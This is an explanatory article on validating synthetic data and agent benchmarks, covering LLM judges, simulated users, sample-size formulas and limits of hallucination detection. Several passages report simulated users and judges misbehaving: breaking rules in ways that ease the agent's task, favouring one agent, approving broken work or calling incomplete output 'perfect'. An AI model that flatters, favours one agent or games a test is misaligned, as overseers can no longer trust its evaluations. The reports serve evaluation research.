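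Giving the judge the right evidence often helps more than using a better judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of good items accepted, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 56.5–58.7% without the source text and 77.5–79.5% with it.

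In one of their examples, an assistant told a user that the passages it had found didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, one of which included a price range, it flagged the answer. A grounding check gives the judge this kind of evidence for records written from a document. For an invented refund ticket, the equivalent evidence is the 30-day rule and the product catalogue entry.

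An uninformed judge can make the output worse if the generator acts on its feedback. In one experiment, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints in a set of instructions. After the model revised its answers on the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the figure fell to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%.

Web search helps a judge check facts that aren't in any source document. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, it improved judges more than extra reasoning did, mostly for weaker models. Training a judge on examples labelled as good or faulty also works, but the gains may not carry over to new data. Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 5,000 such examples per task, and the models improved on similar passages. On outside tests, they got better at judging Chinese text but worse at judging English text and agent records.

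A team can also use human-labelled faults to choose the judge's threshold, which requires no training. The rule that any four of 14 judges can reject a comment came from labelled data, and a different dataset might need two or six. *PADMÉ* (2026) generates pairs of agent records and labels which one is better. People agreed with 73.3% of the labels before filtering by judges and 84.6% afterwards.

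Tang and Qu advise sending flagged records to a person instead of deleting them. This saves good records that the judge flagged because they were unusual, and the person's decisions show how many flags are correct. Bad records that the judge accepted stay in the dataset unless someone also reads a sample of the accepted records.

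## What changes when the generated input is a simulated user?

Testing a chatbot that handles refunds differs from testing a system that processes complete refund tickets, because what a customer writes next depends on the chatbot's last answer. Developers therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer.

The simulator works from a scenario. The shop's might look like this:

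| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the money back for the Halden desk lamp |
| Decision rules | Decline store credit, and accept a new lamp only if the agent refuses a refund |
| Hidden facts | The order number is A-10482, and the switch broke after a week |
| Persona | Impatient, writes short messages |
| Expected final state | The order has the status "refunded", and nothing else has changed |

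At each turn, the simulator reads everything except the last row, along with the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. The agent replies and may call tools that look up or change records in a test database. This continues until the simulator sends an end signal or the conversation reaches a limit. A program then compares the database with the expected final state.

The parts of a scenario have to fit together. For example, a flight number that appears only in the goal would make the task impossible. So for *EVA-Bench*, a test of agents that talk on the phone, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) generated each goal, database and expected final state together. People then reviewed every scenario, and three strong models attempted each one in text form. If any model failed, the team checked whether an error in the scenario was the cause.

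### One reply can change the rest

Suppose the simulated customer accepts store credit in the third message, against its instructions. The agent issues the credit and asks if there is anything else, and the customer says no. Every later message is a sensible answer to the one before it, but the database now shows a credit instead of a refund, and the agent is blamed for the simulated customer's error.

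A check of single messages could catch this mistake if the checker knew the rules. It can't catch an omission, such as the customer never giving the order number, because no single message contains the fault. The omission is clear only when the conversation is over.

In *From Conversation to Query Execution*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) therefore check both levels. They test agents that answer questions about hospital databases. The simulated user starts with a vague question and adds conditions step by step. One model checks each message before it reaches the agent and triggers a rewrite if necessary. Another checks the finished conversation and triggers a rerun if the simulator broke its instructions. The table compares the errors that caused these reruns with the faults that a similar check found in EVA-Bench.

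| Fault of the simulator | Hospital databases, share of errors | EVA-Bench, share of flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a required detail | 41.8% | 28.6% |
| Ends the conversation too early | 19.5% | 63.9% |
| Does something its instructions don't mention | 15.6% | 1.3% |
| Breaks a decision rule | No separate count | 52.9% |
| Breaks a style rule, for example by revealing all its goals at once | 15.4% | Not checked |
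| Other, such as leaking knowledge | 7.7% | Not checked |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because 42.4% of the flagged conversations had at least two faults. EVA-Bench counts an invented request only if it could change the database. Neither column shows how many conversations go wrong, but in EVA-Bench, 12.0% of trials needed a rerun.

The simulators were Gemini-2.0-Flash for the hospital databases and GPT-5.1 for EVA-Bench, so newer models may do better. Lee and colleagues found that when each message from the older model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, was checked, correcting one error could introduce another.

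### Losing track of the goal

Long instructions give a simulator more chances to drift from its goal. For *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 travel-booking workflows of 11 to 38 steps. A simulated traveller might have to try for a train on Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, and switch to a taxi if every train is full. A script set in advance which attempts would succeed, and the agent almost never made mistakes, so nearly every deviation came from the simulator. A workflow counted as a success only if the simulator made every request in the right order with the right details.

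Qwen3 235B failed 137 of the 500 workflows. In the failed conversations, a model judge found 152 cases of goal drift, such as skipping from Monday to Friday, and 136 cases of ending too early. With the team's prompting method, ReUST, 34 workflows failed and the cases of drift fell to 22. Nobody compared the judge's labels with human ones, but the counts of failed workflows don't depend on the judge's labels.

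ReUST has the simulator write a short record before each message, stating the current task, what it has tried, how each attempt turned out and what to do next. Recording the outcomes is essential, since a version that listed the tried and remaining options but not whether the last attempt had worked completed only 35.0% of the workflows. In about half of the runs, the simulator booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other car models on its list. ReUST also needs a capable model. With the smaller Qwen3 32B, ReUST lowered the success rate from 25.2% to 16.8%.

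The agent's way of answering also affects how many workflows the simulator completes. Without ReUST, Qwen3 235B completed 62.8% of them when the agent named only the task and whether it had succeeded, but 92.8% when the agent repeated the details of each attempt. The repetition apparently served as the simulator's memory. A terse agent could therefore score worse in a test because the simulator forgets more when talking to it. With ReUST, the simulator completed 96.0% with the terse answers and 94.2% with the detailed ones.

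### Why a correct final state is not enough

Many benchmarks score a conversation by its final state, so they can miss a simulator that breaks its instructions in ways that help the agent. Suppose a simulated customer wants a refund for a lamp. If the customer says at once that the lamp is 18 days old and within the 30-day limit, the agent doesn't have to look up the date. The refund goes through and the database is correct, but the test was easier than intended.

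Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, measured how often this happens. They sorted the successful conversations into two groups. A true positive (TP) is one in which the agent succeeded and the simulator followed all its rules. A false positive (FP) is one in which the agent succeeded although the simulator broke at least one rule. Their false positive rate is

FP / (TP + FP),

which is the share of successful conversations in which the simulator broke a rule. If 60 of 100 conversations succeed and the simulator broke a rule in 30 of those, the rate is 50%. The usual false positive rate has a different denominator. It would be the share of all rule-breaking conversations that the final-state check accepts.

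The rate of rule-breaking was between 48.1% and 60.6% for five existing ways of prompting a simulator, and 33.6% for the team's own system, ARGUS. A language model decided whether the simulator had broken a rule, so these figures depend on that model's accuracy. Common shortcuts were to reveal key information too early and to give in when the agent struggled.

ARGUS keeps the customer's unfinished business in a stack, a list in which the simulator deals with the top item first. Before writing each message, the simulator can add an item, remove a finished one, change one or leave the stack alone. In a retail test, this reduced the share of conversations with violations of the user's constraints from between 39.3% and 46.6% to 21.7%.

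A more faithful simulator can raise or lower the agent's success rate. With the largest Qwen3 model as the simulator, ARGUS followed its rules better than the standard simulator in both the retail and airline tests. The agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% in the retail test but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% in the airline test. A team that chose the simulator with the higher agent success rate would have picked the less faithful one for the airline test.

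### A validation gate, step by step

EVA-Bench checks the simulator before it scores the agent. The procedure would work like this for a phone call to the shop:

1. A program reads the log to see how the call ended. It accepts the call if the simulator hung up using its end-call tool or if the agent failed to respond. Anything else, such as a lost connection, leads to a rerun. An unresponsive agent doesn't, because that failure is the agent's own and should count.
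2. A model judge, GPT-5.2, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls. It looks for five faults: extra requests that change the database, ending too early, missing information, repeated requests and broken decision rules. It writes an analysis of each, marks each as present or absent, and then accepts or rejects the call.
3. A model that can process audio listens to the simulated customer and rates each turn from 1 to 3. A 1 means that the voice got an important detail wrong, such as a digit of the order number, and a single 1 leads to a rerun.
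4. Only calls that pass every check get a score. A program then compares the final database with the expected one.

Suppose the simulated customer gives the order number and hangs up in the same turn. The call passes the first step because the simulator used the right tool, but the judge rejects it in the second step because the agent had no chance to issue the refund. In the rerun, the customer accepts store credit, which breaks a decision rule, so the judge rejects that call too. The third call passes. If the agent fails to issue the refund in that call, the error is probably the agent's and not the simulator's.

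The speech check caused less than 4% of the reruns. The judge in the second step made no errors in three runs on human-labelled examples, but Bogavelli and colleagues chose it because of that result, so it may be less accurate on new calls. Seven people also reviewed 50 airline calls and found nothing wrong with the simulated customer, but 50 calls are too few to rule out a fault rate of several percent.

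The hospital-database validator did less well when Lee and colleagues checked 100 conversations by hand, finding 10% false rejections and 9% false acceptances. Most of the missed faults were minor, such as the simulated user ending the conversation without asking the agent to double-check its answer. The false rejections happened mainly because the validator has access to the correct database query. It might reject a user who asks about "hypertension" in everyday terms if the query needs particular diagnosis codes. A false rejection only leads to a rerun, but the reruns may favour users whose wording is closer to the database's, which would make the agent's task easier.

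Reruns may also affect some agents more than others. If a simulator makes more mistakes with terse agents, as in the travel workflows, the gate will discard more of their conversations, and those that remain may be easier. Reporting the rerun rate for each agent would at least show how uneven the reruns are.

### Do evaluation suites notice planted faults?

Several research groups have published suites of metrics for rating simulators. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested four of these suites by planting faults. They took real sessions in which people had worked with an agent on projects such as web apps and games, and had GPT-5.6 Terra replay the user's part with a new agent. They then repeated each replay with one of ten faults built into the simulator's set-up. For example, some faults gave the simulated user a different goal,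 while others made it approve broken work or excuse one particular agent's errors.

A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its metrics gave the faulty replays reliably lower scores on average. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, VISTA detected five, and Sim2Real detected none. This criterion is lenient, since VISTA met it for the changed goal even though its best metric scored the normal replay higher in only 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

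None of the four detected favouritism towards one agent. A lenient customer is believable in any single conversation, and the bias shows only when you compare how the same customer treats different agents. This fault is serious in a benchmark because it changes which agent ranks first.

Some scores were even higher for faulty simulated users than for normal ones. When every simulated user in a group had instructions to approve broken work, VISTA's best metric for this fault had an AUROC of 0.01, so it almost always ranked that group above the normal one.

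Zhou and colleagues' own suite detected all ten faults, though they designed it with these faults in mind. It detects favouritism by ranking the agents by the simulated users' reactions and comparing that ranking with one from real users. This works well when all of the favoured agents' replays are biased (AUROC 0.99) but hardly at all when only a tenth are (0.55).

The new suite is also poor at picking out individual bad replays. At a threshold that let through 5% of the replays whose fault concerned the individual user, its best metric kept only 10% of normal replays. Its measures of group behaviour also missed simulated users who stopped too early. The normal simulator's conversations ran longer than real people's, so ending them early made them look more realistic.

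Simulators also went wrong without any planted fault. One simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. It called the results "perfect" both when an agent delivered the two images and when another agent delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. In another replay, the simulated user chose a different topic for the channel than the real user had, and two of the older suites still gave it full marks for keeping to the goal. That case is debatable, since the real user had picked the topic from an agent's suggestions.

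### Simulated users compared with real ones

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do 18 retail tasks from the benchmark τ-Bench with an agent based on GPT-4o. They took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs (from zero to five), so the simulated success rate was 50% by design.

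With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to its overall rate with simulated users, but the gap within each difficulty level averaged 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people on 30.8% of attempts at tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and on only 39.0% of attempts at tasks where its simulated rate was 60%. Some of this difference is probably chance, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may well succeed on the sixth attempt.

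The differences between groups were larger than chance would explain. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often for the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). Changing the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 also raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

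Simulated users were more polite than people, using words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. Simulated users also asked questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user alone was to blame for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users.

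People forget details and misread instructions, so a filter that removes every conversation where the simulated user does the same makes the test fairer to the agent but less like real use. A team comparing agents on a fixed task needs a simulator that follows its scenario, while a team predicting how an agent will do with the public needs one that makes human mistakes about as often as people do.

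### Why some error rates are so low

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (*AppWorld-UL*, 2026) report far fewer errors. They read 312 replies from their simulated user and found only four incorrect. Their set-up differs from the others in several ways.

| | AppWorld-UL | EVA-Bench | Travel workflows without ReUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3 235B |
| Its job | Answer the agent's questions | Pursue a goal, follow decision rules and hang up | Work through 11 to 38 steps in order |
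| What counts as an error | A reply that a person with the same knowledge wouldn't give | A fault that could spoil the result | Any departure from the prescribed requests |
| Unit | One reply | One trial | One workflow |
| Error rate | 1.3% | 12.0% | 27.4% |

An error rate can be much higher when counted per conversation than per reply. If 1.3% of replies are wrong and errors are independent, about 12% of conversations with ten replies contain at least one wrong reply. In AppWorld-UL, however, the simulated user gave only about one reply per task (312 replies in 306 tasks), so its errors had little chance to build up, even though the tasks are long.

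The simulator's job is also much smaller. It has a fixed list of questions and answers, usually one to three entries long. It first decides whether the agent's question matches an entry. If so, it gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide. It doesn't have to steer the conversation, remember which steps are left or decide when to stop, so it can't drift from a plan or end the conversation too early. No experiment has varied the model, the job and the definition of an error separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

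A small role also makes the simulator easier to check, because a program can identify which entries it used. The shop could use such a simulator to test whether its agent asks for the order number before issuing a refund, but not how the agent handles a customer who changes the subject or gives up halfway, because this kind of simulated user only answers questions.

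## How many records must a person read?

The rarer the fault, the more records a person must read. Reading 13 randomly chosen records gives a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 30% of a dataset. For a fault that affects 1%, a 95% chance requires 299 records. Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of records in many synthetic datasets. A case from July 2026 shows how badly an experiment can go wrong when nobody reads any.

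### A false result that survived four checks

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes a mistake in his own experiment on the biases of model judges in Turkish and English. Each item had a factual answer and a hallucinated one, and three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2) had to pick the factual one. The English items came from HaluEval, an existing benchmark. For the Turkish items, DeepSeek wrote both answers from short encyclopedia passages.

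GLM picked the factual answer about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% of the time in English. This 32-point gap looked like a weakness in Turkish, and four further pieces of evidence seemed to confirm it:

1. The gap had already appeared in a first run with 50 items, so the result had replicated.
2. The larger sample of 500 items put GLM's Turkish score between 60% and 68% with 95% confidence, far below its English score.
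3. A causal account fitted the numbers. GLM's makers describe training data that is mostly Chinese and English, and the three judges' scores followed their general ability in Turkish.
4. In a controlled experiment, Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead of DeepSeek. GLM's score rose from 61% to 100%, so GLM seemed to have trouble with DeepSeek's hallucinations in particular.

Then Ballı read 20 of DeepSeek's raw answers and found no usable hallucinations. Most consisted of a polite opener, such as "Tabii ki" ("of course"), and a piece of the next word. His program limited both judging and writing to 5 tokens, which is enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B" but not enough to write a sentence. Gemini's answers came through separate code without that limit, which is why the gap disappeared when Gemini wrote them.

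In the full faulty set, 81.0% of the hallucinated answers were truncated openers, 12.2% copies of the factual answer, and 6.8% other fragments. These shares presumably come from a script that Ballı ran on all the items, since no count out of 20 gives 81.0%. He then raised the output limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out openers. After that, 98.8% of the answers were well-formed, GLM scored 100% on a set of 80, and the gap between the languages disappeared.

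The fault also distorted a real effect. Ballı measured how often each judge preferred an answer that began with a bullet point to the same answer in plain text. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version for 43% of Turkish answers of one or two words, but for 81% of answers with at least 16 words. He would have concluded from the truncated answers alone that DeepSeek prefers plain text.

### Which statistics would have shown it

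Evidence about the judges' choices convinced Ballı. A larger sample estimates whatever the items measure more precisely, and a repeated run has the same faults as the original. In the controlled experiment, Ballı changed the generator but also unknowingly changed the token limit. Pooling the three judges' choices also hid the problem, because their majority vote was right on 96.2% of the faulty Turkish items.

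Simple statistics about the text itself would have exposed the fault at almost no cost.

| Statistic | Faulty Turkish answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 2.1 words | 46.9 words when Gemini wrote them |
| Hallucinated answer identical to the factual one | 12.2% | Should be 0% |
| Truncated conversational opener | 81.0% | Should be 0% |
| Stop reason | Not reported, but almost certainly "length limit" for most | "Finished" for nearly all |

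Most model providers return a stop reason with each output, which shows whether the model finished or ran into the token limit. A limit can distort results even when it is much higher than 5 tokens. In *FindStatBench* (2026), a test in which models write mathematical programs, on 671 tasks GPT-5.4-mini at first failed to write a program that ran. A retry with a limit of 6,400 tokens produced one for 567 of them.

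A statistic helps only if it leads someone to question the records. Ballı had noticed that DeepSeek's answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but he made this part of his causal explanation, reasoning that a short answer gives a weak judge less information. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, reports a similar oversight in a project to sort patients' messages by urgency in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. From the start, a field in one file showed that every record in one evaluation set used a phrase that was also in the training data, but nobody read that field.

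These statistics also can't reveal a fault that leaves the form of the text unchanged. For example, an angry complaint mislabeled "positive" has a normal length, opening and stop reason.

### Wrong answers made by a fixed edit

Ballı argues that the fault he describes was hard to find because a model had written the wrong answers. A program can also make a wrong answer by applying a fixed edit to a correct one, such as changing "refunds within 30 days" to "refunds within 45 days". Another program can then repeat the edit and check that it gets the same text. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, uses five such edits to test model judges without human labels: dropping sentences, reordering them, changing numbers, deleting names, and padding an answer with repeated sentences.

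To show the advantage, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences that contained a number and ran a program that decided at random whether to change the first number in each. It changed 30 sentences and left 20 as they were. Comparing each result with its original correctly sorted all 50 into changed and unchanged.

That outcome was certain in advance, because a skipped sentence is by definition identical to its original. The same comparison would also have caught the copies among Ballı's faulty answers, and a minimum length would have caught most of the rest. The difference between fixed edits and model-written answers matters more when the answers are of normal length. A team knows exactly which words a fixed edit changed, but someone has to read a model's fluent answer to see whether it is wrong at all. Even with a fixed edit, the comparison shows only that the text changed, and a change such as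 reordering the sentences may leave the answer just as good.

Fixed edits can also look unnatural. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a project on detecting mistranslations, turns "The manager contacted the client" into "The client contacted the manager". It doesn't swap pronouns, because swapping "she" and "him" would produce a grammatical error that reveals the edit. It replaces a name only with another of the same kind, such as one place name with another.

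Cruder edits can make a weak detector look good. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare the meaning of an answer with that of its source. The detectors raised no false alarms when the wrong answers were correct answers to other questions, but their false alarm rate was 100% when the wrong answers were plausible errors written by ChatGPT. Edits also cover only the faults that someone programmed. KC lists subtle factual errors and fluent hallucinations among the faults that the five edits leave out.

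### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a share *p* of the records has a fault. A randomly chosen record is then free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* records are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To see at least one faulty record with confidence *C*, a reader needs

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≥ *C*, or (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

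*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a fault rate of 30% and a confidence of 99%, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.7, or 12.9, so 13 records are enough. For a rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, it is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 298.1, so 299 records are needed.

| Share of records with the fault | Records for a 95% chance of seeing one | Records for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
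| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw records for every combination of model, language and prompt before computing any results, and reporting their average length and the share that are copies, openers or fragments. If that share reaches about 10%, the team should fix the generator or leave the combination out. Reading 20 records is enough to reveal a fault like his, which affected every record, but a fault that affects 1% of records has only an 18% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

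The same formula gives an upper bound on the fault rate when a reader finds no faults in *n* records. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a sample of that size would have a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 clean records, the fault rate could still be 1%, and after 20 it could be about 14% (the approximation gives 15%).

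*SynthAVE* shows how a sample with no errors can make a dataset look more accurate than the evidence supports. An expert checked 400 product labels on which the generator and the panel of judges had agreed. The expert overturned 12 of the 300 labels with a split vote and none of the 100 with a unanimous vote. The published estimate that 97.9% of the final labels are correct uses an error rate of zero for the unanimous labels. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the unanimous labels could be wrong. These labels make up about 36% of the dataset, so their errors alone could lower the estimate to 96.8%.

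Finding a few faults doesn't establish the rate precisely either. A clinician found four hallucinations among 60 *MeditronFO* items, which is consistent with any rate from 3% to 16%.

### Which records to read

The formula assumes a random sample, which should be drawn separately from each combination of prompt, model and language. Suppose the shop generates 100 tickets with each of 50 combinations, and every ticket from one combination is broken. Twenty tickets drawn at random from all 5,000 have about a 67% chance of including no broken ones, while a sample of one ticket from each combination is certain to include one. The first 20 tickets in the file would probably all come from a single combination. For a 99% chance of seeing a fault that affects 30% of the tickets from one particular combination, the shop has to read 13 tickets from each combination, or 650 in total.

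The formula also assumes that records are independent. One of Bayizere's evaluation sets had 17,942 rows, but a program had built them all from nine sentences by varying the greeting, the time expression and the closing line. In the same project, one sentence about a fever and a rash became 446 rows, all labelled "urgent", so if that label is wrong, all 446 rows are mislabelled. A person who read 300 of the 17,942 rows would therefore learn little more about the labels than one who read the nine sentences, which takes a few minutes.

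Reading can take a long time when faults are rare or records are long. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, people labelled 1,161 real reviews and found 20 hallucinations, or 1.7%. A detector trained on planted errors flagged all 20, along with 22.1% of the clean reviews. With the detector, a person could have read about 270 flagged reviews instead of all 1,161, though by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 14% of such hallucinations. In *QUEST* (2026), which generates research tasks for agents, a task can come with more than 2,000 lines of checking code and take a person over an hour to inspect. Reading 299 tasks of that length would take one person at least seven working weeks.

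Reading a sample can improve the whole dataset if the faults found share a pattern. For *X-Coder* (2026), which generates programming problems with solutions and tests, people read 150 problems and found that 12.7% had wrong expected outputs in their tests. In 94% of these, the expected output was empty because the problem lacked a standard input and output format. The team then added a rule that removes every such case.

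People can also find faults that pass every automatic check. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reports that a review of 100 generated families of logic puzzles found 15 unusable. In three of them, all the validators gave the same answer because they used the same flawed method.

### What human readers miss

The calculations so far assume that a reader recognises every fault. If a reader notices only half of them, a fault rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the required sample grows from 299 to 598.

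Readers also disagree about what counts as a fault. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two benchmarks of news summaries that people had labelled for hallucinations. Two members of the team reread 141 summaries for which the original label and the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all match. They agreed with each other on 88% of these summaries in one benchmark and 83% in the other. Where both models contradicted the original label, the readers agreed with the models in 71% and 87% of cases. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the readers had seen the models' explanations, which may have persuaded them.

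High agreement between readers needs checking too. *SynthAVE* reports that a second expert agreed with the first on 395 of the 400 labels, but also that the first overturned 12 of the panel's labels and the second only 5. That would mean they disagreed on at least seven labels, not five. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026), two people had the vaguer task of telling synthetic table rows from real ones, and their detection rates differed by 20.6 points on average.

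Some records need an expert reader. Bayizere's first dataset had a million rows in four languages, and the Kinyarwanda phrases came from someone who didn't speak the language. A Kinyarwanda speaker later read them and found them grammatical but not what a patient would say. hamel.dev's *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends using real data when nobody can verify the synthetic data, and lists legal filings, medical records and less common languages as difficult cases.

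Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, answers they couldn't check themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 54% correctly when they saw only the answer, barely better than guessing, and 60% when they also saw arguments for and against it. When the only argument they saw was in favour, they caught about 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 53% when they saw both sides. With 25 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

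### Evidence helps readers more than explanations do

Readers can miss plausible fabrications even when the correct answer is available. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people check details that a model had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong but realistic. One group had the full article, another had the three passages most similar to the answer, and a third had a model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. The first two columns of results were calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

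| Supporting material | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the three groups (81% to 86%), and all three were equally confident, so a team could not have learned from either measure that its readers were missing more than half of the errors. The participants were members of the public and read only three articles. The prompt also told the model to justify the answer, although its output sometimes disputed the answer anyway.

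Explanations can help on other tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were shown a model's predictions while answering questions from the American law school admission test. When the prediction was wrong, they answered correctly 27.5% of the time without an explanation and 47.5% of the time with one. Perhaps the explanations helped because people could check them against the logic question, whereas Irons and colleagues' third group had no article to check the explanation against.

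Sachdeva, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Val-LLM*, built an interface that gives reviewers both explanations and related data. Their example is a table of companies to which a language model has added new columns, such as a score for innovation from −10 to 10. Each score comes with an explanation and the model's stated confidence. The reviewer can check a column in four ways:

- For companies they know, reviewers enter their own score before they see the model's. A large difference, such as −4 against 9.5, is a reason to look closer.
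- They compare the distribution of scores between groups, for example to see whether technology companies score higher than the rest.
- They plot the new column against existing data, such as research spending, and inspect companies that don't fit.
- They test whether the new column changes the result of a practical task, in this case sorting shares into buy, hold and sell.

Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has given their own keeps it from influencing them. Similarly, the two students who judged test inputs worked without seeing how any program had handled them. The shop could have a reviewer choose a sentiment from the customer's quote before seeing the ticket's label. This works only if the reviewer knows enough to answer independently.

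Six people from the team's academic network tried Val-LLM and gave it an average of 75.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, with individual scores from 55 to 92.5. Three found the blind comparison the most useful view. In the statistical views, two participants failed both tasks on distributions, and two failed tasks on the buy, hold and sell results. One participant called the model's explanations "high-level" and didn't use them, and two others partly agreed. Sachdeva and colleagues measured whether people could use the interface and liked it, but not how many wrong values they caught with it.

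## Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Suppose a refund ticket lists order A-10482, which exists in one shop's database but not in another's. A check that reads only the ticket gives the same verdict for both shops, so it must be wrong for one of them.

Flagging such tickets at random doesn't help, because the check flags them with the same probability *q* whether or not the order exists. Its recall on these tickets therefore equals its false alarm rate, so a check that caught 90% of the invented orders would also flag 90% of the real ones.

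This argument assumes only that the record doesn't settle the question by itself. That assumption is false for arithmetic, since a program can confirm that 17 × 23 = 391 from the numbers alone. It is also false for formal proofs and for rules within a record, such as the rule that a refund can't come before the purchase.

Facts a model judge learned in training also count as outside information. They may well include Einstein's birthday, but they won't include whether a small shop issued order A-10482. A lookup in the order database would show whether it did.

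The argument also applies only to the worst case. If a generator tends to invent round order numbers, such as A-10000, a check that flags round numbers will beat chance without consulting a database. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, accepts that no signal inside a model can certify truth in the worst case and that such signals can still be informative on average. The paper's impossibility theorems are narrower than its title suggests. They show that, under certain accounting rules, a model's combined answer is more confident than its parts justify, which can happen even when the answer is correct.

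### Learning from correct examples alone

Perhaps a detector could pick up the missing facts by reading enough true statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study this as a game:

- There is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of them is the real world, but the detector doesn't know which.
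- An adversary shows the detector true statements one at a time. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but every true statement has to appear eventually.
- The detector can ask whether a statement belongs to a possible world and whether the generator can produce it.
- After each step, the detector guesses whether the generator can produce anything false.

The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct after some point, however late. It has unlimited computing power but must succeed for every world on the list, every generator and every order of examples.

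Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible for exactly those lists of worlds that allow language identification, an older problem in which a program has to name the real world from the same examples. (A "language" here is any set of strings, such as the set of true statements.) Their proof turns a solution to either problem into a solution to the other:

- Given a program that identifies the real world, the detector compares the generator's possible outputs with the world that the program currently names, and checks more statements at each step. Once the name is right, it will sooner or later reach any false output.
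- Given a detector, a program can identify the real world by treating each candidate world as if it were a generator's output. It drops candidates that lack a statement it has already seen. The detector eventually flags candidates that contain extra, false statements. In the long run, the first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the real world.

A family of nested worlds shows why correct examples can fall short. Suppose a shop numbers its orders 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only order 1 exists, in world 2 only orders 1 and 2 exist, and so on. There is also an endless world, in which every number is a real order. A generator writes tickets that can mention any number, so it hallucinates in every world except the endless one. The adversary can defeat any detector as follows:

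1. Show orders 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is what the endless world would look like, so the detector must at some point decide that the generator is fine. Say it does so after order 500.
2. Now repeat orders 1 to 500 over and over. This fits world 500, so the detector must eventually decide that the generator hallucinates.
3. Continue with orders 501, 502 and so on until the detector changes its mind again, then repeat the trick.

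If the detector stops changing its answer, it stays wrong in one of these worlds. If it keeps changing its answer, the adversary ends up showing every number, so the actual world is the endless one and the detector never settles on the right answer.

Dana Angluin published a theorem in 1980 that gives the exact condition for identification, and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Each world must have a finite set of true statements that no smaller world inside it contains in full. The endless world has no such set, because any finite set of order numbers has a largest member, such as 500, and world 500 contains the whole set.

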